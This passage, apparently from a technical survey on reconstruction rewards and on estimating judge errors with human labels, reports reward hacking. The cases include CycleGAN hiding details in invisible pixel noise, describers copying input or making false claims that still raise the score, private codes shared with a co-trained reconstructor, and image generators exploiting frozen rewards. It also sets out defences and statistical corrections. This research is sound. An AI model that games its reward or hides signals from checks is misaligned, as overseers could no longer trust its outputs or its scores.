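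In one example, the photograph showed black dots on a white roof, the map showed plain grey, and G's reconstruction had the dots in the right places. G should not have been able to restore such details from the visible map, because many different photographs fit the same map. F had encoded the dots in pixel variations too faint to see. Adding random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 to the map changed the reconstruction almost as much as any amount of noise could, and saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied more slowly across the image had little effect.

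The maps looked realistic and the reconstructions were nearly perfect, so neither part of the training objective gave any sign of the problem.

### Copying and literal translation

Round-trip translation has a simpler loophole. Suppose a developer scores an English-to-French system by using a second system to translate its output back into English, then comparing the result with the original. If the first system copies the English sentence and the second leaves it unchanged, the first gets a perfect score without translating anything.

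A reconstruction reward can also favour a literal translation over a better one, even if the second system makes no mistake. "It's raining cats and dogs" might become "il pleut des chats et des chiens", which would puzzle a French reader but translates back word for word. The idiomatic "il pleut des cordes" might come back as "it's pouring" and score lower.

The simplest way for a model to exploit a reconstruction reward is to copy the input into the candidate. This is possible whenever both are text, but not when the input is a photograph and the candidate is a caption.

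### Describing a model's internal state in words

The most detailed recent evidence comes from a reconstruction reward for explaining language models. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model, the describer, to put an activation h into words. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only this text z and predicts the activation. The describer's reward is

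r = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²,

where ĥ(z) is the reconstructor's prediction. The activation corresponds to the photograph in the caption chain, the text to the caption and the reconstructor to the decoder. There is one important difference: the reconstructor is not frozen. At every training step it also learns to rebuild activations from the describer's latest texts.

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction. Accuracy is usually measured by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 0 for a reconstructor that always predicts the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both the describer and the reconstructor on text summaries written by Claude, which gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and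 0.8. Nothing in the reward itself keeps the texts readable, but a penalty for drifting from the initial describer helped.

When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user was a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. On tests with known answers, the descriptions became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly (from 83% to 86% on one classification test).

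The accuracy of the descriptions did not improve in the same way. The describer made false claims about the text at a substantial and roughly constant rate throughout training, and its writing got worse.

### False statements that help the reconstruction

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time to see which ones the reconstructor relies on. Deleting true claims increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, so the reward favours truth to some extent. But deleting a false claim related to the text's subject increased the error more than deleting an unrelated false one. For example, the describer falsely claimed that a passage about Korean historical records mentioned a particular Korean chronicle, but the chronicle's name still indicates the right subject.

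Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, tested how much truth the reward requires. They trained one describer for Qwen2.5-7B in the normal way and started another on descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. After reinforcement learning, the results were:

| Starting descriptions | FVE | Claims judged true at the start | Claims judged true at the end |
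|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The describer that started with falsehoods conveyed the activation almost as well as the normal describer, even though more than 99% of its claims were false. Training also made the normal describer less truthful.

Training removed some falsehoods. Zhang and Turner also started a describer on texts that all ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage, and the sentence disappeared within 100 of 780 training steps. A sentence that is the same for every activation conveys nothing about any of them and uses up space in a text limited to 150 tokens, so training removes such sentences whether or not they are true.

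Part of the explanation may be that the false descriptions contained some truth. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when told to make everything else up. A describer that started with only the paragraph about the last word reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn to interpret. These experiments used a small model and little data. The describer for Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 64% of themes and 24% of details, although its FVE was lower, at 0.61.

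### Does better reconstruction mean more false claims?

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained describers for three open models and found that the share of unsupported or contradicted claims rose as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that this share stayed flat for Claude models, so the rise may depend on the model or on how the judge counts claims.

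In one example, a singer's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gives it as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The last two wrong names are spelled similarly to "Grizzell", which may help the reconstructor.

Despite such errors, the descriptions carry a lot of information. Of the claims made by four describers that Anthropic released for open models, 76% to 93% were unsupported or contradicted. Yet a judge shown only the description chose the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time.

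Lek and colleagues then changed the reward. They show that with a perfect reconstructor, the lowest expected error for a description z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖,

where μ(z) is the average of all activations that fit z, each scaled to length 1. Suppose an activation points up, down, left or right with equal probability. A description that narrows this to "left or right" is informative, but the average of left and right is zero, just like the average of all four. The description earns nothing for ruling out the other two.

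Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. Ruling out "up" and "down" now helps. The two rewards compare as follows:

| Model | Reward | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Classification accuracy | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 83.7% | 79.7% | 1.63 |
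| | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 80.3% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Original | 77.8% | 84.2% | 1.38 |
| | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 83.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Original | 81.3% | 77.5% | 1.50 |
| | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 78.4% | 0.75 |

The descriptions stayed about as useful and contained fewer unsupported claims, though most of their claims were still unsupported. Flow-NLA does not check whether claims are true either, and the theory does not explain why it should produce fewer false ones. Lek and colleagues also caution that differences in how they ran the models may account for part of the gap.

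### What happens when the reward also penalises false claims

One way to reduce false claims is to add a judge that checks them against the source. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 score each description for accuracy and gave this score about half the influence on the reward. When the judge was used throughout training, false claims became rarer mainly because the descriptions became vague.

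For a notice about a Korean language event at Cornell, the ordinary describer wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola. The supervised describer wrote "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is correct but much less specific. The claim-checking rewards described earlier also let a model avoid errors by being vague.

Adding the judge only for the last 50 of 550 steps worked better. Accuracy improved substantially and vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6, whereas longer supervision made the texts much vaguer. A short phase probably leaves the describer too little time to learn the evasive style.

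Bazzani and Mossing also found the copying loophole. When they gave the describer activations from 12 consecutive tokens (words or word fragments), the verbatim quotations in its descriptions averaged 11.2 tokens, up from 2.8. A reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of the original text reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full system. The describer could therefore get much of the score by quotation alone, although its descriptions did no worse on most other tests.

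Training can also remove useful content from the descriptions without putting false claims in its place. During the first 100 training steps, the descriptions became more likely to reveal how the model had solved a mathematics problem or when a book was written. Over the full 500 steps, they became less likely to reveal either, even though reconstruction improved throughout. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details more useful for reconstruction displaced those more useful to a reader.

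### Identifying something without explaining it

A description can also be accurate enough to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives the example of a description which states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to predict the activation. If the second claim is false, it affects the reward only to the extent that its wording changes the prediction.

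Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a model's behaviour by editing a description of its activation. The model had planned to end a couplet with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit references in the description with mouse references, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. Šekrst and Geld reply that this shows the activation influences the output, but not that the description is right about its role. The support for the description comes from the intervention, not from the reconstruction score, which would have been the same without it.

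Bazzani and Mossing's argument is conceptual, but they cite one experimental result that fits it. Karvonen and colleagues found that such descriptions were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's answer. This could also be because the activations contain little information about whether the answer would change.

A reconstruction reward also cannot check claims in a caption that go beyond what is visible. The decoder could draw the same picture from "a man steals a bicycle" and "a man unlocks his bicycle". Both captions would then get the same reward, even if the man in the photograph owns the bicycle.

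### Do private codes need a co-trained decoder?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes between the describer and the reconstructor by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. This suggests that little of the information depends on exact wording or order.

This test would miss a code made of false content. Suppose the describer mentions a mirror whenever a story contains a lamp, and the reconstructor has learned to read "mirror" as "lamp". A paraphrase or a French translation would still mention a mirror, so the reconstruction would still succeed.

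Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, searched for codes of this kind in small artificial texts. Each text came from a template with slots for facts, so the correct value of every slot was known. To test whether the reconstruction depends on a claim c, Dingeto changed only that claim and measured the drop in the score:

Δ(c) = score(z) − score(z with c changed).

A claim is grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold. A grounded but false claim may be a code, because the reconstructor relies on it even though its ordinary meaning is wrong. Such claims appeared in all five standard training runs. In the affected slots, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true claims by 30 to 80 percentage points.

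Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with an independent one that had never seen the describer's texts. For the slots with codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims remained grounded, so the independent reconstructor was not simply worse at reading. The overall score dropped by 0.17 to 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

These results support freezing the decoder. A frozen decoder would not have learned that "mirror" means "lamp", so the reward would not have reinforced the describer's use of the word that way. But Dingeto swapped the reconstructors only after training, so the experiment does not show what a describer would learn if it trained against the independent reconstructor from the start.

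Codes also may not be the main problem in larger systems. In the released describer for Qwen2.5-7B, the reconstruction score was 0.84, yet a test found that the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The score held up under paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it depends mostly on the general subject of the text. The 2% is a lower bound because the test is insensitive, detecting only 28% of topics that the activation was known to contain.

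### What a frozen decoder leaves open

A frozen decoder cannot learn a new code, but it already responds to some inputs in ways a person would not expect. Chu and colleagues showed this by holding G fixed and searching for a map y that would make it produce a chosen photograph x*:

y* = argmin_y ‖G(y) − x*‖.

Chu and colleagues found that they could make G draw the photograph they wanted from almost any map by making changes too small to see. G had trained together with F, which made it an easier target, and the changes needed became smaller as the joint training went on. They note that earlier attacks of this type on variational autoencoders, another kind of image model, had required visible changes. Using a frozen decoder that was trained separately should therefore make hidden signals harder to create, but does not rule them out.

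Dingeto reports a comparable search with text. Changing a true word in a description to a false one normally lowers the score. When an attacker tried many false words and kept the highest-scoring one, this penalty shrank by about 87%. The attack required no cooperation from the reconstructor, which stayed fixed during the search. Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning also search for high-scoring candidates, although neither specifically targets false ones.

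For captions, the most likely exploits are probably false statements that compensate for the decoder's weaknesses. Suppose the decoder adds pillows to a bed described as having none. If "a low wooden platform" produces a picture closer to the photograph, that false description earns a higher reward. Captions could also accumulate camera terms and style words that help the decoder but mean little to a reader. Such exploits were not dominant in Krestenitis and colleagues' training, since their captions improved on separate benchmarks, but the policy had limited opportunity to find them because training made only one pass through the photographs and penalized drift.

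The risk may be greater when the candidates are pictures, because a picture can contain faint patterns like those in CycleGAN's maps, whereas changes to a caption are whole words that a reader can at least see. A generator could also get the frozen captioner to mention a waterfall by writing "waterfall" on a rock face.

Scoring candidates with a second decoder not used in training can expose some of this. If the reward rises under the training decoder but not under the second one, the policy has probably learned the training decoder's quirks. Paraphrasing captions before the decoder redraws the image should also remove tricks that depend on exact wording, much as JPEG compression removed CycleGAN's signal. Neither test catches a misdescription that works on both decoders, such as the wooden platform.

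Checking claims against the original input avoids the decoder. Dingeto trained a small language model so that simple classifiers, called probes, could read selected facts from its activations. When an attacker could edit the description but not the activations, a probe still ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time, compared with 51%, about chance, for a model without this training. The advantage disappeared for words the training had not covered. In a caption chain, an object detector applied to the photograph could check claims in a similar way, though only for the kinds of object it recognises.

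Rewarding the describer for grounded claims worked less well. The measured share of grounded claims rose, but mainly because the describer merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed what the metric counted. An independent check found no improvement.

### Which artefacts do frozen image rewards produce?

Image generators that train against other frozen models show what exploitation looks like in pictures. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro with several rewards. These rewards score a picture directly instead of reconstructing the prompt, but the generator faces the same kind of fixed target. Each reward left its own mark:

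| Reward | What it scores | Effect on the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | Predicted human preference | Oversaturated colours and striking backgrounds, with a weaker match to the prompt |
| Grounding DINO | Whether an object detector finds the requested objects | Simple scenes centred on the objects, with less variety and realism |
| ORM | Whether a vision-language model judges that the picture matches the prompt | Much the same as for Grounding DINO |
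| HPS and Grounding DINO | Both | Steadier gains, but still oversaturated |

Under all four rewards, the pictures also contained structural faults such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. The rewards mostly failed to detect these faults. In 202 pairs of pictures, each with one faulty and one faultless picture, HPS scored the faultless picture higher in 53% of pairs. Grounding DINO gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs.

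A reconstruction reward for pictures probably has the same blind spot. If the captioner describes a warped racket as "a tennis racket", the racket gets full credit. Simple scenes with a few central objects are also the easiest to describe, so the reward may push the model towards them, as the object detector did.

Hong and colleagues added an artefact detector, which asks the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contains unrealistic faults. They needed only about 200 example pictures to refine the wording of the question. The detector preferred the faultless picture in 80% of pairs, compared with 68% for the best existing reward. They then retrained the generator with and without it, and GPT-4o graded the results on a benchmark called WISE. For the version of Janus-Pro with 7 billion parameters, the scores, from 0 to 1, were:

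| Reward | Match with prompt | Realism | Match with detector added | Realism with detector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.43 | 0.55 | – | – |
| HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.65 |

Combining HPS with Grounding DINO produced images that matched the prompt better than using either reward alone, and reversed the loss of realism that each had caused. A generator can score well on HPS with garish colours, but it needs recognisable objects to score well on Grounding DINO. The combination does not help against faults that neither reward penalises, which the detector can catch. Adding the detector raised realism in every run, but lowered the aesthetic score when the reward included HPS (from 0.65 to 0.58 when HPS was the only other reward).

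A model could produce visible artefacts and still improve overall. Even without the detector, all four rewards improved realism, aesthetics and prompt match in the 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro. The detector is also a frozen model, and it still rates the faulty picture as better in 39 of the 202 pairs. Hong and colleagues trained for about 3,000 steps, and a longer run would give the generator more time to learn to produce the faults that the detector misses.

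## Can the errors be estimated?

A few hundred human labels are enough to estimate how often a chain is wrong and, with more effort, to identify which component causes most of the errors, but not to tell which of the chain's other labels are wrong.

### Measuring the whole chain

The developer starts with a random sample of the pairs that the chain has labelled. People choose the better caption in each pair, and the developer counts how often the chain made the same choice. If it agrees with them on a share a of n pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

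1.96 √(a(1 − a)/n).

With 400 labeled pairs and 60% agreement, the margin of error is 4.8 points, so the true rate is probably between 55% and 65%. Halving the margin takes 1,600 labels, and reducing it to one point takes about 9,200.

This formula assumes the pairs are independent. If ten pairs come from each of 40 photographs, a single photograph that the decoder can't draw may cause several flips, so the real margin is wider. Taking one pair per photograph avoids the problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares reviews of scientific papers, has data grouped in the same way and calculates its margins by resampling whole papers instead of single pairs.

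The labellers shouldn't see the chain's choice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) displayed the judge's verdict on the labelling form, and acknowledges that this pulls people towards the verdict. Labellers also shouldn't skip pairs they find difficult, because the measured error rate would then describe only the easy ones.

### Finding the features that go with errors

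An average of 60% can hide a strong bias. Suppose that people preferred the longer caption in half of the 400 pairs and the shorter one in the other half:

| Caption that people prefer | Pairs | Chain agrees |
|---|---|---|
| The longer one | 200 | 75% |
| The shorter one | 200 | 45% |

The chain chooses the longer caption in 75% of the first group and 55% of the second, or 65% overall, while people choose it in 50% overall. Sorting the pairs by average length could miss this bias completely, because each group would contain both kinds of pair. It is more useful to split the pairs by whether the feature favours the caption that people prefer.

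The 30-point gap in this example has a margin of about 9 points, so it is clearly real. Splitting the sample again by the number of objects in the photograph would leave about 100 pairs per group, with margins near 10 points. A developer who tries twenty features will probably find a difference that is due to chance. It is safer to choose a few features in advance based on the components' known weaknesses, such as caption length, number of objects, written text in the picture and unusual materials.

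This breakdown is still necessary with a more accurate judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that the small model Qwen3-1.7B changed 32% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, while the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7%.

Subtracting the effect of length from the scores can correct a length bias, but it also removes part of the signal if longer captions really are better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) simulated this problem for rankings. The correction helped only when the correlation between the feature being corrected for and true quality was below about 0.50 with 30 candidates, or below 0.22 with 15. The paper uses 40 human-labelled items to decide whether to apply the correction.

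### Replacing one component at a time

A breakdown by feature shows when the chain fails but not which component causes the failure. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) proposed having people do a component's job and measuring how much the final output improves. They tested this on a captioning system with three parts. A detector listed words for the things in a picture, a language model wrote 500 candidate captions from those words, and a reranker chose the best one. Crowdworkers corrected each part's output on 1,000 images, and other workers rated the resulting captions.

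Correcting the detector improved the system by 18%, correcting the language model by 3% and correcting the reranker by 27%. The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker.

Some corrections made the captions worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. When workers removed the word, they exposed a weakness in the language model, which gave a bear in glasses a low probability and wrote about a person instead.

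In the redrawing chain, a person would replace the decoder by producing a picture from the caption, probably by editing a generated one until it matched the text. This person shouldn't see the original photograph, since the decoder doesn't. Nushi and colleagues likewise hid the image from the workers who corrected the language model. To replace the metric, people look at the original and two redrawings and choose the closer redrawing. When the candidates are pictures, substitution takes much less work, because a person only has to write a description.

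The developer then measures agreement with human preferences for all four combinations, using the same pairs each time. The figures here are invented:

| | DreamSim compares | People compare |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 draws | 60% | 66% |
| People draw | 72% | 85% |

Replacing the decoder gains 12 points if the metric is still DreamSim, but 19 if people already do the comparing. The metric gains 6 or 13 points in the same way. Since neither order is the correct one, the usual solution is to average them, which gives each component's Shapley value:

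decoder: (12 + 19)/2 = 15.5 points
metric: (6 + 13)/2 = 9.5 points.

These add up to the full 25-point gain. The remaining 15 points of disagreement persist even when people do both jobs, so they come from the premise that a caption is better if the picture can be recovered from it, and better components can't remove them.

However, part of those 15 points may be noise in the human labels. If each label comes from one annotator who matches the majority 87% of the time, as estimated earlier for HPDv2, even a perfect judge would disagree with 13% of the labels. The developer needs several labels per pair before attributing the gap to the premise. Human-made pictures are also imperfect decodings. Substituting them removes drawing mistakes but keeps some of the defaults, since a person who reads "a table in a living room" may well draw a wooden one.

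Replacing both components gains 7 points more than the sum of the gains from replacing each alone, because DreamSim misses some of the improvement in the drawings. One component can also hide all of the improvement in another. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) studied an agent that invests in a simulated market. One component infers whether the market is rising, stagnant or in crisis, and a second generates possible future returns for that state. Giving the agent the true state brought no clear gain (0.04 ± 0.15 on the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk), even though the first component inferred the state poorly. The generator reproduced only 29% of the true difference in average returns between rising markets and crises, so better information about the state barely affected the agent's decisions. Bypassing the generator raised the ratio by 0.68.

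Alzahrani therefore labels a replacement "unresolved" if it produces no gain but a later component could have hidden the improvement. For instance, better-drawn backgrounds might look worthless as long as the metric responds mainly to foregrounds.

The interaction between components is hard to measure precisely because it is a difference between two differences. In Alzahrani's test of three repairs in every combination, interactions appeared to account for 55% of the total gain, but the interval from six runs included zero. With 400 pairs, the 7 points in the example could easily have a margin of error as large. The individual gains are more reliable, because using the same pairs for each combination cancels some of the sampling error.

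The same procedure works for a rubric chain. Experts write the rubric in place of the first model, and people apply it in place of the verifier. Comparing the verifier with a panel of stronger ones, as described earlier, is a cheaper version of the second substitution.

### Automated fault attribution

Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, avoid human labels by testing whether each component is consistent. They alter an input slightly, for example by adding fog to a photograph, and run the system on both versions. Every component has rules for how its output may change. An object detector passes if the objects it finds in the foggy picture are among those it found in the clear one, with the same labels and nearly the same positions. A run counts as a failure if any component breaks a rule. The blame for component i is then based on

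FC_i = (failed runs in which component i breaks a rule) / (all failed runs),

divided by the sum of these values for all components.

For the redrawing chain, a developer could paraphrase each caption and check that the decoder draws the same objects and the metric returns nearly the same score. If the decoder fails its check in 80 of 100 failed runs and the metric fails its check in 40, this method assigns 67% of the blame to the decoder and 33% to the metric. But the metric's score may have changed only because the decoder drew a different picture, in which case the method blames the metric for the decoder's inconsistency.

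Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that the scores show correlation rather than cause, that people must write the rules and may leave gaps, and that the method treats the effects of different alterations as independent. In their test on three image classifiers, the estimated accuracies were within two points of the true ones. The method ranked their custom network as the weakest, although VGG16 was less accurate by 0.16 points.

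A more basic limit is that a component can be consistent and still be wrong. A decoder that draws a wooden table for every paraphrase of "a table" passes the test, even though the text doesn't mention wood. The method is practical to run on a whole dataset and can find components that react badly to small changes, but it can't replace a comparison with human judgement.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

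Human labels can also correct an average computed from machine labels. Suppose that a verifier accepts 54% of a policy's responses. Some of those are bad, and some of the rejected ones are good. If θ is the true share of good responses, the verifier accepts a share

p = θ·TPR + (1 − θ)·FPR.

Solving for θ gives an estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (p − FPR)/(TPR − FPR) = (p − FPR)/J.

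If human labels show that the verifier accepts 90% of good responses and 30% of bad ones, J is 0.60 and θ is (0.54 − 0.30)/0.60, or 40%. The verifier's raw figure of 54% therefore overstated the policy's quality by 14 points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that, with these error rates, the raw figure is too high when the true share of good responses is below 75% and too low when it is above.

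Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous responses. They had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs and used a random tenth of the human votes to estimate the model's error rates. Over 100 random splits, the correction reduced the bias in the win rates of all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time.

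The correction fails when there are too few labels of one kind. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labelled examples of one category for a film dataset, and three of the four corrected percentages were negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged no defects in a batch of conversations where people confirmed 23. In that case the formula gives zero or less whatever the error rates are, because there are no flags to scale up.

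A small J is a problem here too, as it is when correcting rewards. The caption chain in the length example chooses the longer caption in 75% of the pairs where people do and in 55% of the pairs where they don't, so its J is only 0.20. At that value, an error of two percentage points in the estimated false-positive rate moves the corrected result by about five points.

### Prediction-powered inference

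Another way to combine the two kinds of label is to measure the judge's average error on the labelled sample and subtract it. This is prediction-powered inference:

θ = machine average on the large set + (human average − machine average) on the labelled set.

Suppose the verifier accepts 54% of 100,000 responses. In a labelled sample of 400, it accepts 56% while people accept 41%. The estimated share of all the responses that people would accept is 54 + (41 − 56), or 39%.

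If the machine labels are poor, adding them can make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. A refined version therefore gives them a weight λ:

θ = human average + λ(machine average on the large set − machine average on the labelled set).

The weight that minimises the variance is close to 1 when the judge tracks human labels well and close to 0 when it doesn't. For the verifier it is about 0.58, so the estimate becomes 41 + 0.58 × (54 − 56), or 39.8%.

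The methods differ a lot in precision. These are the 95% margins, in points, for 400 randomly chosen human labels and a practically unlimited number of machine labels. The verifier's task is to estimate the share of good responses, and the caption chain's is to estimate how often people prefer the longer caption:

| Method | Verifier (J = 0.60) | Caption chain (J = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.8 | ±4.9 |
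| Rogan-Gladen | ±6.6 | ±23 |
| Prediction-powered, unweighted | ±4.4 | ±6.0 |
| Prediction-powered, weighted | ±3.9 | ±4.8 |

With the weighted method, 400 human labels combined with the verifier's labels give as much information about this average as roughly 613 human labels alone. Combined with the caption chain's labels, they give as much as roughly 418, so hundreds of thousands of machine labels add only as much information as about 18 more human labels.

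In both columns, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is less precise than the average of the human labels. Lee and colleagues calculate that, with a judge equally accurate on good and bad answers, the estimate is more precise only if the judge is right more than about 85% of the time and the true share is not too close to 0 or 1. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

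Rogan-Gladen's one advantage is that its error rates remain valid when the share of good answers changes, as long as the judge still treats good and bad answers each as it did before. The prediction-powered estimate becomes biased when the share changes, because the judge's average error depends on the mix of good and bad answers. This suggests that a developer using Rogan-Gladen could measure the error rates once and reuse them for every new model.

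Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly such reuse can go. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. The results for Gemma's lead over Qwen were:

| Method | Estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
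| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Weighted prediction-powered, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates made a wrong conclusion look much stronger. The weighted prediction-powered method got the direction right but overstated the lead, and its interval excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting J separately for each model and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between models.

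All of these methods need a suitable sample. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) notes that prediction-powered corrections fail when the choice of items to label depends on their unknown true values. These methods also correct only averages. Knowing that people prefer the longer caption in 50% of pairs rather than 65% does not show which pairs to relabel, so a reward model trained on the original labels would still learn the bias.

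### How many human labels a judge can save

The weighted prediction-powered estimate is as good as any unbiased method can be in the usual setting, according to Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, n human labels are worth at most

n/(1 − ρ²)

labels, however many verdicts the judge adds. They then prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge is no better than the model it evaluates. A judge of this kind can at best double the value of the human labels. An evaluation that needs 1,000 human labels still needs 500.

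In the theorem, "no better" means that the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. The proof also assumes yes-or-no verdicts, labelled items chosen at random, and an estimator that uses only the verdicts, not the content of the items.

A judge that agrees closely with human labels doesn't necessarily reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly. A judge that rejects all the wrong answers and a ninth of the right ones agrees with the human labels 90% of the time, and using it makes each human label as informative as 1.8 labels without it. A judge that accepts every answer also agrees 90% of the time, but it saves no labels.

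On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama-2-7B. It always stayed below two when GPT-4 judged conversations on MT-Bench. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers helped somewhat.

The saving can exceed a factor of two. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to four. Dorner and colleagues also expect larger savings where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where plenty of data is available to train a specialised judge. Comparing two pictures seems easier than writing a good caption, so a redrawing chain might qualify in principle, but at 60% agreement it is far from benefiting. If the trained captioner wins half of its comparisons against the old one, the theorem's condition doesn't hold, since 60% is more than 50%. The general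 limit still applies, though, and with ρ² around 0.04 the saving is about 4%.

The limit concerns measurement. Training on machine labels can still work, because a reward model can average out many of their random errors, as the one trained on the caption chain's labels did. But checking whether it worked still takes about as many human labels as before.

### Estimating errors without human labels

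If several chains label the same pairs, how often they agree tells us something about their accuracy. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979 as a way to combine the opinions of several observers. It starts by treating the majority vote as the truth and estimates each observer's error rates against it. It then recalculates the probable true labels, giving more weight to the observers who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

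With three chains that err equally often in both directions, the calculation is short. Let g_12 be the share of pairs on which chains 1 and 2 agree, and let c_12 = 2g_12 − 1. If the chains make their errors independently, c_12 is the product of (2 × accuracy − 1) for the two chains, so

(2 × accuracy of chain 1 − 1)² = c_12 · c_13 / c_23.

If any two chains agree on 68% of the pairs, each c is 0.36, and the right side is also 0.36. Its square root is 0.6, so each chain seems to be 80% accurate. Accuracies of 20% would produce the same agreement, so the method has to assume that the chains are usually right. On a group of pairs where a common bias makes all the chains usually wrong, the method treats their wrong answers as correct.

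Shared errors make the method overestimate accuracy even when the chains are better than chance. Suppose each of the three chains is only 60% accurate. If their errors were independent, any two chains would agree on 52% of pairs. If their errors have a correlation of one third, they agree on 68%, and the formula again gives an accuracy of 80%. Correlations of this size are realistic, since the average was 0.21 in Hossain and colleagues' main panel and 0.39 in Kohli's.

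Kohli tried the Dawid-Skene method on the panel of nine judges described earlier. It was right on 70.7% of the items, slightly less than the simple majority vote at 72.0%. On a different reasoning task, it did slightly better than the majority, 89.5% against 88.7%. Even unanimous agreement was weak evidence that the judges were right. In the first test, all nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

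The method also assumes that every item belongs to one of a few classes. *AGORA* (2026) points out that this assumption fails when quality varies continuously, and derives a lower bound on the resulting error. Caption quality varies continuously, and captions of similar quality are harder for every chain to compare, which causes shared errors.

Redrawing chains can also agree on a wrong answer because they share a premise. Three chains with Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1-schnell and SDXL-Turbo as decoders would all assume that a better caption allows a better redrawing, so they may all prefer a caption that is accurate but unreadable. The 15 points in the substitution example would not appear in their disagreements. Agreement is still useful for choosing what to check. Human labels on 100 unanimous pairs would show how far to trust the chains when they agree.

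### When to measure again

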